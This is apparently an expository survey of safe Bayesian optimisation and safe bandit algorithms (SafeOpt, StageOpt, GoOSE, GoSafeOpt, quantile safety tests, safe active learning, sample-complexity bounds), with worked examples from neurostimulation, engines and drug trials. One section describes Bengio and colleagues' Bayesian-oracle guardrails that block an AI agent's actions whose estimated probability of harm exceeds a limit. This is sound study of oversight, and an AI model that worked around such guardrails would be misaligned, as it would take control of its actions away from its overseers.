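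Halving ε roughly quadruples the sample bound. A larger norm bound also raises it by increasing β², and a less smooth kernel raises it by increasing both γ and β, which depends on γ. Since γ grows with the number of samples, t* appears on both sides of the condition, and the bound is finite only if β²γ grows more slowly than t.

t* is useless as a forecast of how long the search will take. Suppose that nine currents are reachable in the example, with B = 10 and ε = 0.1. Even with β at its minimum of 10 and γ at its value for a single sample, t* would be at least 400,000. At the gripping patient's rate of eight trials a day, that would take more than a century. The theorem is valuable because it proves that the search will finish without an unsafe sample and identifies what makes the search slow.

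### Several safety functions

The version of SafeOpt in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* estimates f and each safety function separately. A setting joins the safe set only if it passes step 2 for every safety function, and the algorithm samples the candidate with the largest uncertainty in any one function's estimate.

The theorem also holds with q safety functions, but each trial then returns q + 1 readings, and γ has to cover all of them. The rule for choosing samples also compares uncertainties across functions that may have different units. The paper suggests dividing each uncertainty by the prior scale of its function, so that the function with the largest numbers doesn't dominate the choice.

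### Where the samples go

The same paper reports a run in which SafeOpt tuned two numbers in the position controller of a quadrotor (a small four-rotor aircraft) over 30 flights, each with a one-metre change of position. The first three flights used settings very close to the seed, to establish that a safe region existed. The next flights were spread coarsely over the whole safe region, and later ones concentrated around the best setting. No flight fell below the safety threshold, and the final controller was smooth and fast, whereas the first had performed poorly. The run used β = 2 instead of the multiplier in the proof, so it shows that the search works in practice but does not test that multiplier.

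The algorithm takes many of its samples on the border of the safe set, because a GP is usually least certain far from its data and the farthest settings that the algorithm may sample are on the border. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* describes the early behaviour as almost pure exploration for this reason.

The safe set expands slowly past its border when g is small there, because a pessimistic estimate of 0.4 at a setting guarantees the safety only of neighbours within 0.4/L. In the example, SafeOpt would need about four more readings at 4 mA, if they too averaged 0.6, to add the single candidate at 4.5 mA. A finer grid would allow shorter steps, but the number of candidates grows quickly when there are many parameters.

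Those four readings would also be of little use. The score at 4 mA is at most about 0.80, so by the Lipschitz condition the score at 4.5 mA is at most 1.30, while the algorithm already has a guaranteed 1.78 at 2 mA. SafeOpt would test the border anyway, since 4 mA still counts as an expander. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticizes SafeOpt more generally for expanding the safe set in all directions, including those already known to be suboptimal. Expanding through a poor stretch may be the only way to reach a better region, but it wastes samples if no such region exists.

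### Why the search cannot cross a gap

Suppose g falls to 0.3 at 4.5 mA and −0.2 at 5 mA, then rises to 2.7 at 8 mA. SafeOpt will never try 8 mA, even though it is safe and is the best current.

This follows from step 2. If x guarantees that x′ is safe under the Lipschitz condition, the condition also guarantees the safety of every setting no farther from x than x′, including all those on the straight line between them. So no step from one setting to another can jump over an unsafe region. A chain of steps can go around one if there is a safe route, but with a single dial there is none.

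Sui and colleagues build this limit into their definition of success. Starting from a set S, the settings that an algorithm can add in one step if it learns g to within ε are

{ x : g(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ 0 for some x′ in S }.

Repeating this step from the seed set until it adds no new settings gives the reachable set. The theorem compares the algorithm's final answer only with the best setting in that set.

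The search cannot reach some safe settings even when no unsafe gap separates them from the seed. In the example, a current has to score at least 0.5 to guarantee that its neighbour half a milliamp away is safe, so a safe stretch that scores 0.3 blocks the search just as an unsafe one would. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) removes the Lipschitz constant and bases reachability on the GP alone, but its target is still the best setting reachable from the seed. A designer who knows a safe setting in each region can put them all in the seed set. Otherwise, the choice of seed may determine the final result.

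### Expanding first, or only when it matters

StageOpt expands the safe set and optimises within it in two separate phases, whereas SafeOpt does both at once. It first samples only expanders, always choosing the most uncertain one, until the safe set stops growing. It then runs an ordinary optimiser such as GP-UCB inside that set. StageOpt therefore doesn't need to compare the uncertainty of f with that of g, and each phase can use a different kind of measurement. For example, a clinician could ask a patient only about comfort at first, and measure grip strength later.

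Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on 30 random problems with 10 seeds each. StageOpt enlarged the safe region at least as fast and reached a good setting sooner, but the gains were modest, and on the simplest problems the two performed about equally. They also tested a standard constrained method that allowed each sample a failure probability of 0.1/100, to match a whole-run δ of 0.1 over 100 samples. This limit made the method so conservative that it failed to find the best setting, so a per-sample test doesn't necessarily need fewer samples than SafeOpt if the designer still wants the whole run to be safe.

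Expansion can still take many samples when the phases are separate. With the tetraplegic patient, the physicians became confident that StageOpt had reached the whole safe region only after 300 to 400 of the 564 trials, more than half of the total.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) as an add-on to any ordinary optimiser. GoOSE tries to expand the estimated safe set only when the optimiser proposes a setting outside it. The optimiser chooses from the settings that could still turn out to be safe. If its proposal is already in the estimated safe set, GoOSE samples it. If not, GoOSE samples safe settings that would help to decide whether the proposal is safe, until it can either add the proposal to the set or rule it out. If the proposal is ruled out, the optimiser makes another.

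After the three trials in the example, GP-UCB would propose 1 mA, where its optimistic estimate is highest. That current is already in the safe set, so GoOSE would sample it immediately. GoOSE would run trials at the border, 4 mA, only if GP-UCB proposed a current beyond it.

The worst-case bound for GoOSE is essentially the same as SafeOpt's, because an unlucky sequence of proposals could force it to explore the whole reachable set. But on random functions of one and two variables, Turchetta and colleagues found that GoOSE's average shortfall from the best reachable setting decreased faster than SafeOpt's or StageOpt's. The advantage was larger with two variables, where the border is longer and more of it is irrelevant. These tests used a fixed β of 3, like most practical work.

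In the paper's simulated grid worlds, GoOSE needed 40% as many samples to find a first safe path to a target as an earlier method that adapts SafeOpt to moving agents. On terrain maps of Mars, it needed 30% as many. The earlier method cannot take a target into account, so these comparisons measure the benefit of using one, and the reduction in samples for Bayesian optimisation may be quite different.

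### Jumping with a backup controller

StageOpt and GoOSE save samples, but neither can reach a safe region disconnected from the one where it starts. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) found such regions when tuning the controller of a robot arm. It can reach them because a trial on a robot takes time, which lets the algorithm replace a controller that starts to go wrong before any harm occurs.

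GoSafeOpt alternates between two stages. The local stage works like SafeOpt but also records the states the robot passes through during each safe trial. The robot's future depends only on its current state and the controller, so a controller that has taken the robot safely onwards from a given state can do so again from that state. Each recorded state therefore has a backup controller.

In the global stage, the algorithm tries a setting outside the safe set and monitors the robot at short intervals. It switches to a backup controller if the robot is about to move so far from the recorded states that a backup would no longer be guaranteed to save it. If the trial finishes without a switch, the setting must be safe, and the local stage can expand a new region around it. The search ends when the global stage finds no more regions.

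An earlier algorithm, GoSafe, used the same idea but had to explore robot states and controller settings together on a coarse grid. Sukhija and colleagues report that this was already difficult with more than three state dimensions. GoSafeOpt instead records only the states it visits. When they ran it on a real arm with seven joints, it performed considerably better than SafeOpt. They also prove that, under their assumptions, it finds with high probability the best of all safe settings, including those SafeOpt could never reach.

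GoSafeOpt's assumptions are much stronger than SafeOpt's. The algorithm must observe the robot's state, and the designer must know how far the robot can move between two observations. Safety must depend on the worst moment of the trial rather than on a total, because a backup cannot undo harm that has already accumulated. GoSafeOpt also keeps the trial safe without requiring the setting being tried to be safe by itself. By design, it may start a trial with a controller that would crash the robot if left alone, and rely on switching to a backup in time. This can work for a robot arm that moves predictably between observations, but not for a pulse of current that hurts a patient as soon as it arrives.

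## How a per-sample threshold becomes a rule for choosing samples

SafeOpt and related algorithms are designed to keep a whole run safe. If a designer requires only that each sample be safe with probability at least α, a much simpler test is enough. It needs no Lipschitz constant or norm bound, and an algorithm can apply it to one candidate setting at a time.

### From a probability to a multiplier

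Given the data, g(x) has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability that g(x) is at least 0 is therefore Φ(μ(x)/σ(x)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Let β be the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is the number that satisfies Φ(β) = α. Then x is safe with probability at least α exactly when μ(x)/σ(x) ≥ β, or

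μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0.

The left side has the same form as the pessimistic estimate in SafeOpt, but here β depends only on α. In the stimulation model, after the single reading of 1.5 at 3 mA, different thresholds give these limits:

| α | β | Highest current allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9995 | 3.29 | 3.42 mA |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 3.58 mA |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 3.77 mA |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 4.19 mA |
| 0.5 | 0 | no limit |
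| 0.2 | −0.84 | no limit |

When α is above 0.5, β is positive and the rule is pessimistic, because it subtracts a multiple of σ from the predicted mean of g. At α = 0.5, β is zero and the rule uses only the mean. Below 0.5, β is negative, so the rule adds a multiple of σ and becomes optimistic. It can then allow a setting whose predicted mean is unsafe. For example, a setting with μ = −0.5 and σ = 1 has a 31% chance of being safe, which is enough for α = 0.2.

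A larger σ makes a setting harder to approve when the threshold is above 0.5 (a pessimistic rule) and easier to approve when it is below 0.5 (an optimistic rule). For example, the setting with μ = −0.5 passes the optimistic test with σ = 1, but with σ = 0.1 it would almost certainly be unsafe and would fail.

A threshold below 0.5 can be useful when few settings are safe. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) remarks that researchers don't usually consider such thresholds, since they give at most the confidence of a random guess. Tebbe and colleagues, sensibly for an engine, likewise rule out any trajectory on which the predicted mean drops to the limit, because its risk of failure is then at least one half. But a random guess is right half the time only if half of all settings are safe. If one setting in a hundred is safe,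 a threshold of 0.2 is twenty times better than guessing. HdSafeBO, a later method for problems with very many parameters, relies on an optimistic test.

With several safety functions, a setting has to pass the test for each. If the model treats the functions as independent, their probabilities multiply, so a setting that just meets a threshold of 0.95 on each of three functions satisfies all three with a probability of only 0.86. To raise that to 0.95, the designer would need a threshold of 0.983 for each function, which increases β from 1.64 to 2.12.

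### Why choosing settings does not spoil the probability

Algorithms choose settings that are expected to score highly or provide a lot of information, and choosing this way may favour settings whose safety the model overestimates.

In a correct Bayesian model the worry is unfounded. The algorithm computes the next setting xₜ from the data before sample t. Once those data are fixed, xₜ is fixed too, so the choice reveals nothing about g that the posterior does not already include. The posterior probability at xₜ is still the right one, however the algorithm arrived there. Averaging over all the data that could have come up gives

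P( g(xₜ) ≥ 0 ) = E[ P( g(xₜ) ≥ 0 | data before t ) ] ≥ α.

Zimmer and colleagues handle the same dependence in their union-bound proof. They point out that g is a fixed function, but its value at the chosen setting is random because the choice depends on earlier noisy readings.

Breaking ties with a coin toss does not invalidate the argument either, because the coin is unrelated to g. The argument fails if the choice uses information about g that is missing from the model's data. For example, a clinician might override the algorithm because of something the patient said, without entering the remark as a reading. The model's probability would then no longer describe the setting the patient receives.

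Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, use a threshold of 0.977, which corresponds to β = 2. They argue that this probability applies to a point drawn independently at random. They warn that because an acquisition function chooses the points, the true risk may be higher than stated.

Selection raises the risk that a sampled setting is unsafe, but if the model is correct, the risk cannot exceed the 2.3% threshold. A setting drawn at random from the estimated safe set usually passes the test by a comfortable margin, so well under 2.3% of such draws might be unsafe. An acquisition function that favours uncertain settings will choose more settings near the border of the set, where the risk approaches 2.3%.

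The risk can exceed 2.3% only if the model is wrong. That is quite possible, because Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer re-estimate the kernel's parameters after every reading, often from few data. A search for informative settings can then lead to the places where the estimates are wrong. Still, in their experiments the share of safe samples stayed above 95% with every acquisition function they tried.

### The strict demand is the same rule at a higher α

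The designer can get a whole-run guarantee over N samples by keeping the same test and using the union bound to raise α to 1 − δ/N. For 100 samples and δ = 0.05, this means α = 0.9995 and β = 3.29. Even if failures were independent, β could fall only to 3.28.

Some theorems need a larger multiplier because they cover more than the settings an algorithm samples. The table compares four cases, using 10 candidate settings and δ = 0.05 where those values apply.

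| What the guarantee covers | Failure probability allowed each time | β |
|---|---|---|
| Each sample separately, α = 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.64 |
| All 100 samples together | 0.0005 | 3.29 |
| All 10 candidates at each of the 100 samples | 0.00005 | 3.89 |
| All 10 candidates throughout an endless run (value at sample 100) | 0.0000003 | 5.48 |

The last value comes from the formula that Srinivas and colleagues use for GP-UCB on a finite list of |X| candidates:

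β² = 2 ln( |X| t² π² / (6δ) ).

The formula for β uses a bound on the normal distribution: a normal variable lies more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2). The allowed failure probability δ has to cover every candidate and every future sample. δ cannot be divided equally over a run with no fixed end, so the formula gives sample t a share of 6δ/(π²t²). These shares add up to δ over an endless run, but they shrink quickly, so β rises from 3.40 at the first sample to 5.48 at the hundredth. With the exact one-sided quantile in place of the exponential bound, β at the hundredth sample would be about 5.0.

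SafeOpt needs this wider coverage because it compares candidates by their optimistic estimates and never removes a setting from the safe set. If the designer cares only about safety, candidates the algorithm never samples don't matter. The algorithm can recompute the test before each sample, and a setting that passed earlier may fail later.

If the Bayesian model is correct, the strict and relaxed constraints are the same rule with different values of α. The strict one needs more samples only because it leaves the algorithm a smaller set to choose from. It tightens slowly as the run gets longer. A 95% guarantee needs β = 3.29 over 100 samples and β = 4.42 over 10,000.

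This equivalence depends on averaging over the prior. SafeOpt's frequentist multiplier, which came to 13.3 in the stimulation example, has to work for every g within the norm bound, including functions that are very unlikely under the prior.

### How far one reading reaches

A simple case shows what β costs in distance. Suppose the kernel is squared exponential with length scale ℓ and unit variance, the prior mean is 0 and there is no noise. One sample has given a safety value v above 0. At a distance r from it, the covariance is c = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), and the posterior has

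μ = cv and σ² = 1 − c².

The test μ ≥ βσ, with β above 0, becomes c²v² ≥ β²(1 − c²), or c² ≥ β²/(v² + β²). Since c² = exp(−r²/ℓ²), taking logarithms gives the largest distance at which a setting still passes:

r = ℓ √( ln(1 + v²/β²) ).

| β | Reach when v = 1 | Reach when v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 0.56ℓ | 0.95ℓ |
| 3.29 | 0.30ℓ | 0.56ℓ |
| 5.48 | 0.18ℓ | 0.35ℓ |
| 10 | 0.10ℓ | 0.20ℓ |

The reach depends on v and β only through their ratio. Changing from a per-sample threshold of 0.95 to a whole-run guarantee over 100 samples doubles β, so a reading has to be twice as far above the safety limit to give the same reach. When β is large compared with v, the reach is close to ℓv/β, so doubling β roughly halves it.

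A single sample slightly exaggerates the relative difference between the two rules. Suppose the algorithm takes its second sample at the edge of what the first one allows, and the safety value there is 1 again. The limit then moves out to 1.21ℓ from the first sample with β = 1.64 and to 0.80ℓ with β = 3.29, so the looser rule reaches 1.5 times as far instead of 1.9 times. The ratio falls because the stricter rule's two samples are closer together, and two close readings without noise give a good estimate of a smooth function's slope. Noise would remove much of that advantage.

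Readings can show a setting to be safe only within a limited distance of the data, however many there are, as long as β is positive and the prior mean is at or below the safety limit. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of safety at any setting farther than a given distance from all the data. The bound holds for any kernel whose covariance fades with distance, and for any acquisition function.

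In the paper's example, ten noisy readings lie in one safe region, the length scale is about 0.126 and β is 2. No setting more than 0.56 (about 4.5 length scales) from the data can pass the test. A second safe region lies more than 0.7 away from the first, so the search will never find it. The 0.56 limit is a worst-case bound, and the range a search actually explores is smaller.

Their remedy keeps α unchanged and adds data from a similar machine, if engineers have already measured one. A joint Gaussian process for the two machines can then use the old readings to predict safety on the new one. In the example, this gives enough confidence in the second region for the algorithm to sample there. The safety of those samples depends on how well the model has captured the relation between the machines, because nobody has taken a reading in that region on the new one.

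### Thresholds below the base rate

Far from the data, a Gaussian process reverts to its prior, so the probability that a setting is safe approaches Φ(m/s), where m is the prior mean and s is the prior standard deviation. This is the model's base rate of safety, the probability that a setting is safe under the prior alone.

If α is below the base rate, every unexplored setting far from the data passes the test. The algorithm may then jump to any setting unless readings have lowered its probability of being safe below α, and it still formally obeys the safety threshold. If α is above the base rate, distant settings fail until readings near them raise that probability enough.

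The table gives the reach of one noise-free reading of v = 1 under three priors, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Prior mean | Base rate | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 1.33ℓ | 0.90ℓ | 0.62ℓ | 0.45ℓ | 0.28ℓ |
| 0 | 50% | no limit | no limit | 0.94ℓ | 0.56ℓ | 0.30ℓ |
| 1 | 84% | no limit | no limit | no limit | 0.68ℓ | 0.31ℓ |

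At the strictest threshold, the three priors give almost the same reach, but at α = 0.5 the reach is either less than one length scale or unlimited, depending on the prior. A designer who relaxes α therefore has to choose the prior much more carefully. Even a threshold of 0.8 places no restriction on unexplored settings under the third prior, while under the first it keeps the search within 0.62ℓ of the sample.

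A threshold below the base rate can still rule out settings, but only after a bad reading. Under the third prior with α = 0.8, a reading of −1 would exclude everything within about 2.2 length scales. The first bad reading may itself come from an unsafe sample.

Li and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis. They consider a threshold trivial, and of no interest for safe learning, if the prior already meets it, because any setting then counts as safe unless there is evidence against it. Zimmer and colleagues avoid this case in their experiments by giving the safety model a prior mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 (the first prior in the table), so that the algorithm treats unknown areas as unsafe. This prior helps explain how an algorithm can use a loose threshold and still explore outwards from its initial data.

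The model's base rate may differ from the true one. Many users set the prior mean to zero out of habit. When they also shift g so that the safety limit is zero, the model starts from a base rate of 50%. If only 5% of settings are actually safe, an algorithm with α = 0.4 will jump freely into regions where 95% of settings are unsafe.

### Safe active learning

In safe active learning, the quantile rule is the standard safety test. The algorithm discards the candidates that fail it and samples the most uncertain of the rest. Several papers write α for the allowed probability of being unsafe, and some write β for the square of the multiplier.

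In 2015, Schreiter and colleagues used a Gaussian process classifier to separate safe regions from unsafe ones. They derived an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on a simple control problem, keeping an inverted pendulum upright. *Data-efficient and safe learning with Gaussian processes* (Schreiter, 2020) develops separate schemes for static measurements and for systems in motion, again with an upper bound on the probability of failure.

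Most later work predicts a safety value instead of a safe or unsafe label. Zimmer, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning how to safely explore dynamic systems*, prefer this because such a model accounts for the distance to the critical level and so approaches the boundary slowly. If the pressure limit is 18 MPa, readings of 10 and 17.9 MPa are both labelled "safe", but an algorithm should be much more careful about its next step after the second reading.

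#### Testing a whole trajectory

For a trial that passes through many settings, such as a fuel-injection ramp, testing each point separately isn't enough. If a ramp has five points and each is safe with probability 0.95, the probability that the whole ramp is safe can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95, depending on how strongly the values at the five points are related.

Zimmer and colleagues therefore use the probability that all the points are safe together. This probability has no simple formula, so they estimate it by drawing many versions of g from the posterior along the ramp and counting how many draws stay safe.

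This means a strict threshold also takes a lot of computing time. Tebbe and colleagues show that the number of simulated paths needed for a borderline ramp grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α). Raising α from 0.95 to 0.9995 multiplies the number by about 100, because failures become so rare that many paths must be simulated before any occur. The test equipment and its staff are idle while the simulations run.

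Their solution is to simulate the middle of the distribution and calculate the tail. For each simulated path, they find the largest shortfall of g below its predicted mean, as a fraction of that mean. Let m̃ be the median of this number and s̃ the largest value of σ/μ along the ramp. If μ is positive everywhere and m̃ is at most 1, then

P( ramp is unsafe ) ≤ 1 − Φ( (1 − m̃) / s̃ ).

A ramp therefore passes if 1 − m̃ ≥ βs̃. Estimating the median takes far fewer simulated paths than estimating the probability of a rare failure. For a single setting, m̃ is 0 and s̃ is σ/μ, so the test reduces to μ − βσ ≥ 0. On a longer ramp the bound can be higher than the true risk, so the algorithm may reject some ramps that meet the threshold. Apart from errors in estimating the median, it won't accept a ramp that misses the threshold.

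#### What the experiments measured

When Zimmer and colleagues ran a simulated system with four inputs without any safety test, more than 40% of the trajectories were unsafe on average over five runs. This held for both their own acquisition function and an older one based on the slope of the prediction.

They also prove that the model improves at the same guaranteed rate with or without the safety constraint. With n trajectories and d inputs, the average of their uncertainty measure shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)^(d+1)/n. But the result with the constraint covers only trajectories inside the areas that the algorithm considers safe at the time. A search that never left its initial safe area would also satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't establish how quickly that area grows under a stricter α.

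The 2022 overview by Zimmer and colleagues describes a test on the fuel system of a real car, in which the algorithm controlled the engine speed and the fuel pump. The pressure never exceeded its limit of 18 MPa. The researchers compared the model trained on the algorithm's data with models trained on two conventional test signals, ramps and chirps (oscillations of changing frequency). When tested on one conventional signal, the algorithm's model did at least as well as the model trained on the other. The errors were fairly large throughout because the model was very simple. We can't tell from one run without a violation whether the true risk per trajectory was close to the threshold or far below it.

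*Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer, 2022) reduces the number of samples needed without relaxing α. Its algorithm learns several related quantities at once and can choose which of them to measure next, while applying the usual test with a separate model of g. In one application, the outputs were the hydrocarbons and oxygen in an engine's exhaust, and the engine's temperature had to stay below a limit. Because the two outputs are physically related, a reading of one also improves the prediction of the other. For the same number of samples, the test error was lower than with conventional safe active learning.

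Glass, Ensinger and Zimmer (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations*, apply the threshold to systems that evolve by themselves from a chosen starting state. Their Gaussian process models the function that gives the state's rate of change, so the algorithm has to draw possible versions of that function, simulate each one forward in time and count how many keep the state within its limits.

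In a simulated oscillator, both parts of the state had to stay between −4 and 4 for three units of time. The algorithm had a good model after two or three measurements, while choosing measurements at random took much longer. The algorithm also learned more quickly which starting states were safe. The comparison shows that choosing informative measurements helps, but it doesn't isolate how a higher threshold affects the number of samples needed.

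Both the 2022 overview and Glass and colleagues base the choice of α on the harm a violation would cause, with a value close to 1 for serious damage and a lower one if a violation only wastes some time.

### Limiting the harm of single actions

The same test can apply to the actions of an artificial agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies guardrails, which are checks that block an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit C. The simplest guardrail averages the probability of harm over all theories of the world, weighted by each theory's plausibility given the data. This is a per-sample threshold with α = 1 − C, but it doesn't assume that anything is Gaussian.

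The test was a simulated game of up to 25 steps, in which an agent chooses at each step among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, so seeking high rewards conflicts with staying safe. Over 10,000 games, the averaging guardrail prevented all explosions when C was small but allowed many when C was larger.

At C = 0.1, explosions were common even with a guardrail that used the true theory. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is about 93%. Setting C to 0.002 would keep that chance to at most 5%, by the union bound.

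Bengio and colleagues also tested a more cautious guardrail, which uses the highest probability of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory. Its guarantee is closer to the frequentist kind, in that with high probability its estimate never falls below the true risk. The guarantee requires a very low bar for plausibility, but with a low bar the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little, though it rarely exploded. With a moderate bar, the guardrail performed much like simple averaging, and sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward.

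## What theorems say about the price of never failing

SafeOpt's worst-case bound for nine currents, which comes to at least 400,000 samples, is an upper bound. SafeOpt may need far fewer samples, and another safe algorithm may need fewer still, so the bound doesn't prove that strict safety requires many samples. Proving that the strict constraint requires more samples than the looser one takes a lower bound on the number that any strictly safe algorithm needs. That lower bound must also exceed the number that some algorithm needs under the looser constraint. Few results establish both numbers.

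Much of the relevant theory concerns bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and receives a noisy reward. Bayesian optimisation is a bandit problem with many related arms. Some theorems give the number of samples a learner needs to identify the best arm. Others bound the regret, which is the total shortfall over a run compared with using the best safe arm every time. If regret grows more slowly than the number of samples T, the average shortfall per sample shrinks towards zero.

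### Finding the limit as well as the best drug

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) considers a trial that must find the most effective of several drugs without giving anyone a toxic dose. In its simplest model, a drug's effect and toxicity both rise in proportion to the dose, at unknown rates. Each sample is one dose of one drug and returns noisy measurements of the drug's effect and toxicity.

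Let rᵢ be the effect of drug i per unit of toxicity. If the toxicity limit is 1, rᵢ is also the largest effect the drug can safely have, so the best drug is the one with the highest ratio, r*. Write Δᵢ for the gap r* − rᵢ. With a noise variance of 1 and a probability of at most δ of naming the wrong drug, the expected number of samples is at least

(2/3) · ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ (1 + r*² + rᵢ²) / Δᵢ²,

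where the sum runs over every drug except the best. Without r*² and rᵢ², this would have the familiar form of the lower bound for ordinary bandits. The two extra terms are the cost of learning where each drug's safety limit lies. An error in the toxicity reading at the highest safe dose shifts the estimate of that dose, and the resulting error in the drug's best safe effect is rᵢ times as large.

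One of the paper's test problems has five drugs with ratios of 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. For δ = 0.05 and a noise variance of 1, the formula gives a lower bound of 34 samples, compared with 15 without the extra terms for locating the limits.

Wang and colleagues prove this lower bound for a learner that may use any safe dose from the start, so it doesn't count the samples a real trial needs to verify that a dose is safe. Their algorithm does verify doses. It measures each drug at the highest dose verified so far, uses the readings to verify a higher one, and drops a drug once another is clearly better. It still matches the lower bound up to constants, logarithms and terms that don't depend on the gaps. Verification takes few samples because the model is linear, so readings at a low dose predict the toxicity of every higher dose. However, the terms that don't depend on the gaps can matter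 in small problems. One of them is the eighth power of 1 over the toxicity limit, which is already 256 per drug for a limit of 0.5.

A learner allowed to overdose would also have to locate the limits, but it would get a stronger signal. At ten times the highest safe dose, a linear response is ten times as large while the noise is unchanged, so the learner would need about a hundredth as many samples. Real responses level off, so the reduction would be smaller.

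Wang and colleagues also treat a more realistic model, in which effect and toxicity rise with the dose in an unknown way. The learner cannot rule out a drug using safe doses alone, because the effect might rise steeply just below the limit. A reading slightly above the limit can rule the drug out, since the effect at any lower dose can't be greater. They therefore let the toxicity exceed the limit by a small amount, ε_safe. Part of their upper bound grows as 1/ε_safe², so halving the permitted overshoot quadruples that part.

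In a simulated drug trial based on this second model, the algorithm needed roughly half as many samples as SafeOpt, and neither gave an unsafe dose. The number of samples SafeOpt needs therefore depends partly on how it explores, and a better algorithm can reduce it without relaxing the safety constraint.

### A safe answer from unsafe samples

If only the final answer has to be safe, the learner can choose whichever arms rule out each alternative in the fewest samples. Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues study this problem for linear bandits in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022). In their setting, an arm's reward and safety are both linear functions of its known features, and the learner may sample unsafe arms as often as it likes.

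Suppose there are three unrelated settings:

| Setting | Value below the best | Safety g | Cheapest way to settle it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | show that it is safe | 1/0.5² = 4 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.5 | show that it is unsafe | 1/0.5² = 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.01 | show that it is worse | 1/0.5² = 4 |

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a learner would need 1/0.01² = 10,000 samples to prove that setting 2 is worse or that setting 3 is unsafe. The BESIDE algorithm requires neither proof, and its total on the same scale is about 12. In an experiment with 100 arms, it used about half as many samples as a method that first classified every arm as safe or unsafe and then looked for the best.

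Camilleri and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed by any learner that must identify the best safe arm, x*, exactly. For each rival arm, the bound includes the samples needed for whichever of the two ways to rule it out takes fewer. It also includes the number needed to prove that x* is safe, which grows as 1/g(x*)². If x* lies exactly on the limit, no finite number of noisy samples can prove it safe.

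BESIDE doesn't match this bound in general. The bound is an "oracle" bound because it describes a learner that already knows the best arm and which way of ruling out each other arm takes fewer samples, and only has to verify them. A real learner must find out which way takes fewer samples. Camilleri and colleagues suspect that the true minimum is higher than their lower bound and closer to what BESIDE achieves, but they leave the proof for future work.

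A safety constraint barely increases the number of samples needed if the samples may be unsafe and the answer may both fall short of the best value and miss the safety limit by up to ε. In the worst case, finding such an answer is no harder than finding a good arm with no safety constraints, and extra constraints add only a logarithmic factor.

### When the best action lies on the limit

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) requires that, with high probability, every action in the run is safe. The learner observes only a noisy reward, with no measurement of safety, but it can still learn about safety because the reward and the constraint depend on the same unknown parameters.

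Amani and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-LUCB, begins by choosing random actions from a small region the designer knows is safe. It then chooses the action with the best optimistic reward among those that pass a pessimistic safety test. This test can exclude the best action, which an ordinary optimistic algorithm can always choose. They call the resulting loss the regret of safety.

How long this loss lasts depends on the safety gap g(x*), the margin by which the best safe action x* stays within the limit. Once the uncertainty is smaller than the gap, x* passes the test and the algorithm performs like one without a constraint. The random phase must last for a time proportional to 1/g(x*)², so halving the gap makes the phase four times as long. If the designer knows the gap and it is positive, regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as without a constraint, but if the gap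 is zero, the proven rate is T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

The positive-gap case is less useful than it looks in the main setting, where the reward is linear and the actions form a convex set. A positive gap there means that the best safe action doesn't touch the safety limit, so it would also be the best action with no limit. So whenever the constraint rules out a better action, the gap is zero and only the slower rate applies.

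Amani and colleagues give no matching lower bound, so the slower rate may be a weakness of the algorithm or its proof. In their overview of safe linear bandits, Camilleri and colleagues describe √T regret as attainable, but the algorithms they cite differ in what the learner observes and must guarantee.

### Safe on average or safe every time

Some of these algorithms require each action to be safe with high probability, while others require the constraint to hold only in expectation. An algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), which is in the second group, draws each round's action from a distribution whose expected cost is within the limit.

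The expectation form can permit a lot of harm. Suppose one dose has an effect of 1 and a safety value of +1, and another has an effect of 3 and a safety value of −1. A learner that chooses between them with equal probability has an average effect of 2 and an expected safety value of 0, which satisfies the constraint, but half of its patients get an unsafe dose. Under the high-probability form, it would have to give everyone the first dose, for an effect of 1. Regret is therefore measured against a different target under each form, so algorithms with the same regret rate can produce different results.

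*On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints* (Zhou and Ji, 2022) applies a similar idea to the smooth functions of Bayesian optimisation. Its motivating examples are soft constraints, such as a cloud service's response-time limit that up to 5% of jobs may exceed. The algorithm gives violations a weight φ and samples wherever the estimate of f plus φ times the estimate of g is highest. It raises φ for the next round if the estimate of g at the chosen setting is negative, and lowers φ if the estimate is positive.

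Zhou and Ji's method needs no safe seed or estimated safe set. It requires only that some random mixture of settings be safe on average, with a margin. They prove that both regret and violation grow roughly as γ_T√T, where γ_T is the maximum information gain. The smaller the margin, the more the constraint adds to the regret.

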